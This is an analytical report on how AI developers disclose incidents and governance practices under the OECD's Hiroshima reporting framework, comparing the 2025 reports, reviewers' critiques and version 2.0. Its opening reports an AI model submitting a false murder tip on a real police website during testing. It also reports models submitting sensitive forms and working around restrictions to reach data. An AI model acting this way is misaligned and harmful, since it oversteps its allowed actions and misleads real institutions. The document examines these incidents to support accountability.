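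On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model submitted the form.

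Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed two days later. The company described several kinds of unintended model behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. It had notified every US government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

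Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and a company with a high threshold for "appropriate" might not have shared them. Anthropic did well on the range of people it told but much worse on timing. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and any time it then waited, and a condition such as "when appropriate" doesn't limit either.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on outside reports. The police could not have used a bounty or a feedback form, because they didn't know that an AI model had sent them anything. The incident was a malfunction during a company's own testing, with no malicious user involved. Microsoft said that this type of event had caused none of its incidents in 2024.

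OpenAI's case is less detailed. Fortune also reported that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models in September 2026. This is more than it committed to in 2025, when it promised public posts only for incidents with broader impact. A framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, would improve on OpenAI's 2025 answers if it specified which behaviour the company must disclose and how soon. Readers can't tell from the six published cases what threshold OpenAI applied, because they can't see any cases it left out.

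## What reviewers found vague or missing

Three research teams have studied the first-round reports as a set. The OECD summarised what the filers wrote, a team in Japan interviewed companies that had filed, and a team in the United States read 24 reports and surveyed people who might use them. All three wanted reports that are easier to compare. None of them checked the answers against a company's internal records, so they could judge the quality of the disclosure but learn little about how good the safety work was.

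### Three studies of the first round

Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito wrote the OECD's September 2025 analysis of 20 reports. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies are building AI governance into their wider corporate structures. It mentions dedicated teams, specialised committees, board-level oversight, incident response plans and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures".

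The summary gives no figures for any of this, so board oversight could be common or rare among the 20 filers. Of the five large American developers, only OpenAI and Microsoft named a board committee in their answers on governance and training. The word "greater" is also hard to support, because there are no earlier reports to compare these with. Companies may well share more than they used to, but the reports only show what they said they were doing in 2025.

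For the Japanese study, Ema and colleagues interviewed 11 companies that had filed reports (University of Tokyo, 2025). Seven were Japanese (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten) and four were American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). According to slides on the findings (University of Tokyo, 2025), filers did not know whether a question concerned one AI system or the whole company's policies. They were also unsure whether to answer as a developer, a provider or both, and whether they were writing for governments, clients or the public.

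Interviews are a good way to find out why an answer is vague, since the text alone can't show whether the writer was confused or evasive. But a company has a reason to blame the form for its own vague answers. Anthropic was not among the 11, so the study doesn't show why the company answered so many questions with links.

The third study, by Bogen and colleagues, came from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit. It combined a reading of 24 reports with interviews and a survey with 110 responses. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. In the questionnaire, only people familiar with the framework received the question about what information was missing. The survey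 is therefore weak evidence about what readers in general want. The reading of the reports is much stronger evidence, since anyone can repeat it.

The Brookings study also disclosed several ties to the companies under review. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are unrestricted donors to Brookings, which says that donations did not influence the findings. Joshua Meltzer, one of the ten authors, had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. The authors also thanked for feedback Amanda Craig, whom an OECD (2025) press release had quoted as Microsoft's senior director of public policy for responsible AI. Despite these ties, some of the study's sharpest criticism is of large developers.

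### Where the answers were thin

About a third of the 24 filers used links extensively. Some used them to add detail to an answer, while others gave a link and little else. Anthropic (2025) answered the form's first question, about how it classifies risks, only by naming a section of its Transparency Hub. Larger companies with many public documents tended to rely on links, and smaller ones more often wrote out their answers. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, submitted 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic.

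Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information", although they have the staff to provide more. These companies instead link to documents they write and revise themselves. The information is still public, but the links make it hard to trace how a company's incident policy changed from year to year.

Most filers also failed to separate what they were doing from what they planned or were testing, which matters a great deal for incident handling. A company that reports that senior managers review serious incidents may have held such reviews for years or approved the idea the week before. The reviews could have caught problems in 2025 only if the company was already holding them.

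The reports also included few numbers, though Microsoft gave a count of sensitive-use cases. Companies described their testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or other results that would show whether the testing worked.

The gaps differed by type of company. Telecommunications and IT service firms wrote methodically about committees and legal review but said little about risks specific to the most capable models. Many small developers described their testing in detail but covered governance only briefly. Some developers of the best-known models wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how these work in practice.

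Bogen and colleagues blamed the form for part of this. Many questions were about whether a company does something, which invites a "yes" and a general description, and the accountability questions drew little information about how companies assign responsibility. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, likewise attributed some of the wide variation between reports to the lack of structure. But the form does not explain every difference, since Microsoft and Google received the same question about how they document their response to incidents, and only Microsoft described a procedure.

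To get fuller answers, the Brookings study suggested that the OECD add sub-questions. Its examples would have a report explain:

- how the company decides which risks to deal with first;
- which harms its governance covers, both everyday and extreme;
- whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure;
- who decides in high-risk situations and how a problem reaches them;
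- at what points in a product's life the company identifies, records and approves risks, and who is responsible each time;
- whether the board oversees this work;
- which measures go beyond the legal minimum.

The reviewers also wanted filers to state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was, when the audit took place and what it found. Filers would not have to commission an audit. A company could write that no outsider had checked its incident procedure, and readers would at least know how far to trust the description.

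### The case for a looser form

Open questions are practical because very different organisations can answer them. A rigid form written for Microsoft would have made little sense to a Korean school. Bogen and colleagues accept this and warn that demands for too much detail could drive small companies away. That is a good reason to ask small companies for less detail, but not a reason to let OpenAI leave out who makes its final release decisions.

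Some details are confidential for sound reasons. Filers told the Japanese researchers that disclosure to clients can be particularly sensitive or difficult when a company sells to other businesses, and the OECD found that such companies mainly disclose information through contracts. A supplier that leaves incidents out of its public report may therefore still tell its customers about them. But confidentiality can't justify every omission. A company could publish how many times its safety committee met, or how many launches it delayed, without identifying a client or an unfixed flaw.

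The filers objected most strongly to ranking. According to the OECD, participants feared that it "could penalise honesty and deter participation". For example, a company that searches thoroughly for incidents and reports 50 could rank below one that barely looks and reports none.

The Japanese researchers recorded a milder version of this objection. Many companies opposed ranking or scoring that ignored differences between business models, a position that would still allow comparisons between similar companies. The University of Tokyo (2025) gave the same advice to auditors, rating agencies and the media. Bogen and colleagues add that the companies were objecting to a scoring system the Japanese team had proposed. NTT, one of the interviewed companies, regards AI risk management as an area for collaboration, not competition, according to the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a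 guide for people who write these reports.

The argument about honesty counts against scoring companies on the number of incidents they report, but not against scoring them on whether they answered the question, which would favour the company that reported 50. The filers also have their own interest in how closely they are compared, which they did not stress. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in its practices, although careful companies also lose if readers can't tell them apart from the rest.

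Other critics think the real problem is that reporting is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* objects that no one evaluates the reports, so an organisation can answer every question while making false statements or describing poor practices. It proposes that governments require reports by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. This would bring in companies that did not submit reports, such as Meta, but it would not make the answers more accurate unless someone also checked them.

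### How outside assessments compare

Outside groups have also assessed the same companies, mostly from other documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly publishes an index of developers' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises OpenAI for strong external testing. This fits what OpenAI told the OECD in 2025, when it named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo, as partners. That claim was already fairly credible because any of the four could have contradicted it.

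OpenAI's 2025 report doesn't say what happens if management disagrees with the group of senior leaders that reviews launches. In the index, the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which is probably the same group. If so, the group's recommendations are not binding, and someone who read only OpenAI's report could easily have believed that the group had more power than it does.

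When a company answers with a link, the linked document can later change. Anthropic's 2025 answer on governance relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0 of that policy changed the conditions under which the company would pause. The 2026 index calls on Anthropic to reverse what it describes as a "walk-back on pause commitments".

Among twelve developers with published frontier safety frameworks, only Anthropic documents a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, but it named no such person in its answers to the OECD on governance and training. Seven of the twelve give internal auditors no role in their frameworks, so the wording of the OECD's questions does not fully explain why the first-round reports lack detail about independent checks.

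The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) judges incident reporting against the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The authorities also receive a timeline, a description of the harm and an analysis of the root cause.

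By comparison, OpenAI and Microsoft told the OECD that they notify governments when the law requires it, but gave no deadline. The European code shows that a developer can make a precise commitment on incident reporting without revealing anything about a particular incident, though it does not prove that OpenAI or Microsoft reports slowly.

These assessments have weaknesses too. A score for a safety framework measures what a company has written, so a good score and a confident report to the OECD may both rest on the same untested promises. The Future of Life Institute also gives credit for political positions. It lists OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow AI development as one of the company's strengths, although that call is not evidence of how OpenAI handles its own incidents.

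Board oversight is even harder to assess from outside. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported early warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit was not overseeing the business as closely as the company's restructuring agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access it needs to do so. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's statement that a board committee oversees risk decisions. But the group campaigns against the restructuring, and it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

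### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD addressed several of these criticisms in its second questionnaire. It tested the new version with organisations from seven countries, and developers again helped design it. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft contributed through an informal task force led by the OECD.

The table compares the first-round questions with those in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

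| Subject | First round | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Not mentioned | A box to tick for board oversight (21) |
| Release decisions | How does testing show that a system is ready to leave development? (1c) | Who has the authority to decide, on what evidence and with whose approval? (2A) |
| Governance | How is AI risk management part of it? (4a) | Which bodies advise, which decide and which are finally accountable? (21A) |
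| Use of incident reports | Yes or no (1d) | How do they change risk assessments and lead to corrections? (2B) |
| Incident records | Does the company keep them, and how? (4d) | The same, with an optional note on when staff must tell senior leaders or outsiders (23, 23A) |
| Bug bounties | Last part of a three-part question (1e) | A separate question, with links or details required (4, 4A) |
| Sharing | Two questions, one of them on public reporting of incidents (4e, 4f) | With whom, by what route and what type of information? (3 to 3D) |
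| Number of incidents, response times | Not requested | Not requested |

Question 2A is the biggest improvement. In 2025, a company could describe several committees without revealing which of them could stop a launch. Companies must now say something about who decides. They can still answer vaguely, but the question is so direct that a vague answer will be easier to recognise.

The box for board oversight is much less informative, because "oversight" is as vague here as it was in OpenAI's 2025 report. The written answer to 21A may be more specific if the company chooses to explain what its directors do.

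The new version is arguably a step back on public reporting of incidents. The OECD used to ask directly whether a company reports incident-related information to the public. Now it asks how the company shares "relevant information", and the company can tick "Publicly". A company that publishes research on new types of attack but never discloses its own incidents could tick that box in good faith. It can be more specific in its answer to the next question, which is about the type of information it shares.

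The OECD did not adopt the proposal on audits. Version 2.0 mentions independent auditors only as one of the groups with which a company may exchange reports or collaborate. It also has no question about whether safety teams are independent of product teams, and its incident questions still do not define "incident".

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also points out that the OECD does not ask which AI risks a company is exposed to or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk committee, the committee's powers and its bug bounty without naming any risk they are meant to reduce.

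### The 2026 reports

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports for the year. Nineteen came from newcomers and 16 from first-round filers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and apparently Google. Ten of the 35 were from France, which had no filers in 2025 and held the G7 presidency when the new version came out. Most of the newcomers use AI or build applications with it, so developers of the most capable models are now an even smaller share of the total.

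Amazon and SoftBank were not on the list, although in May the OECD had named both among more than 50 organisations that pledged to report. Four others had also pledged but were not yet listed: Mistral AI and three other first-round filers, ABEJA, KYP.ai and Preferred Networks. All six may still keep their pledges, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, and Amazon also filed late in 2025. But the OECD's next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026, so later reports will probably be left out.

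A company's answers can differ between the two years because the questions changed. If Google left the board out of its governance answer in 2025 and ticked the box for it in 2026, its directors may have taken on a new role, or the company may have been asked about the board for the first time. The question on incident records allows a fairer comparison because its main wording has barely changed. If Google described an actual log or review in 2026, instead of the general assurance it gave in 2025, that would be a real improvement in disclosure.
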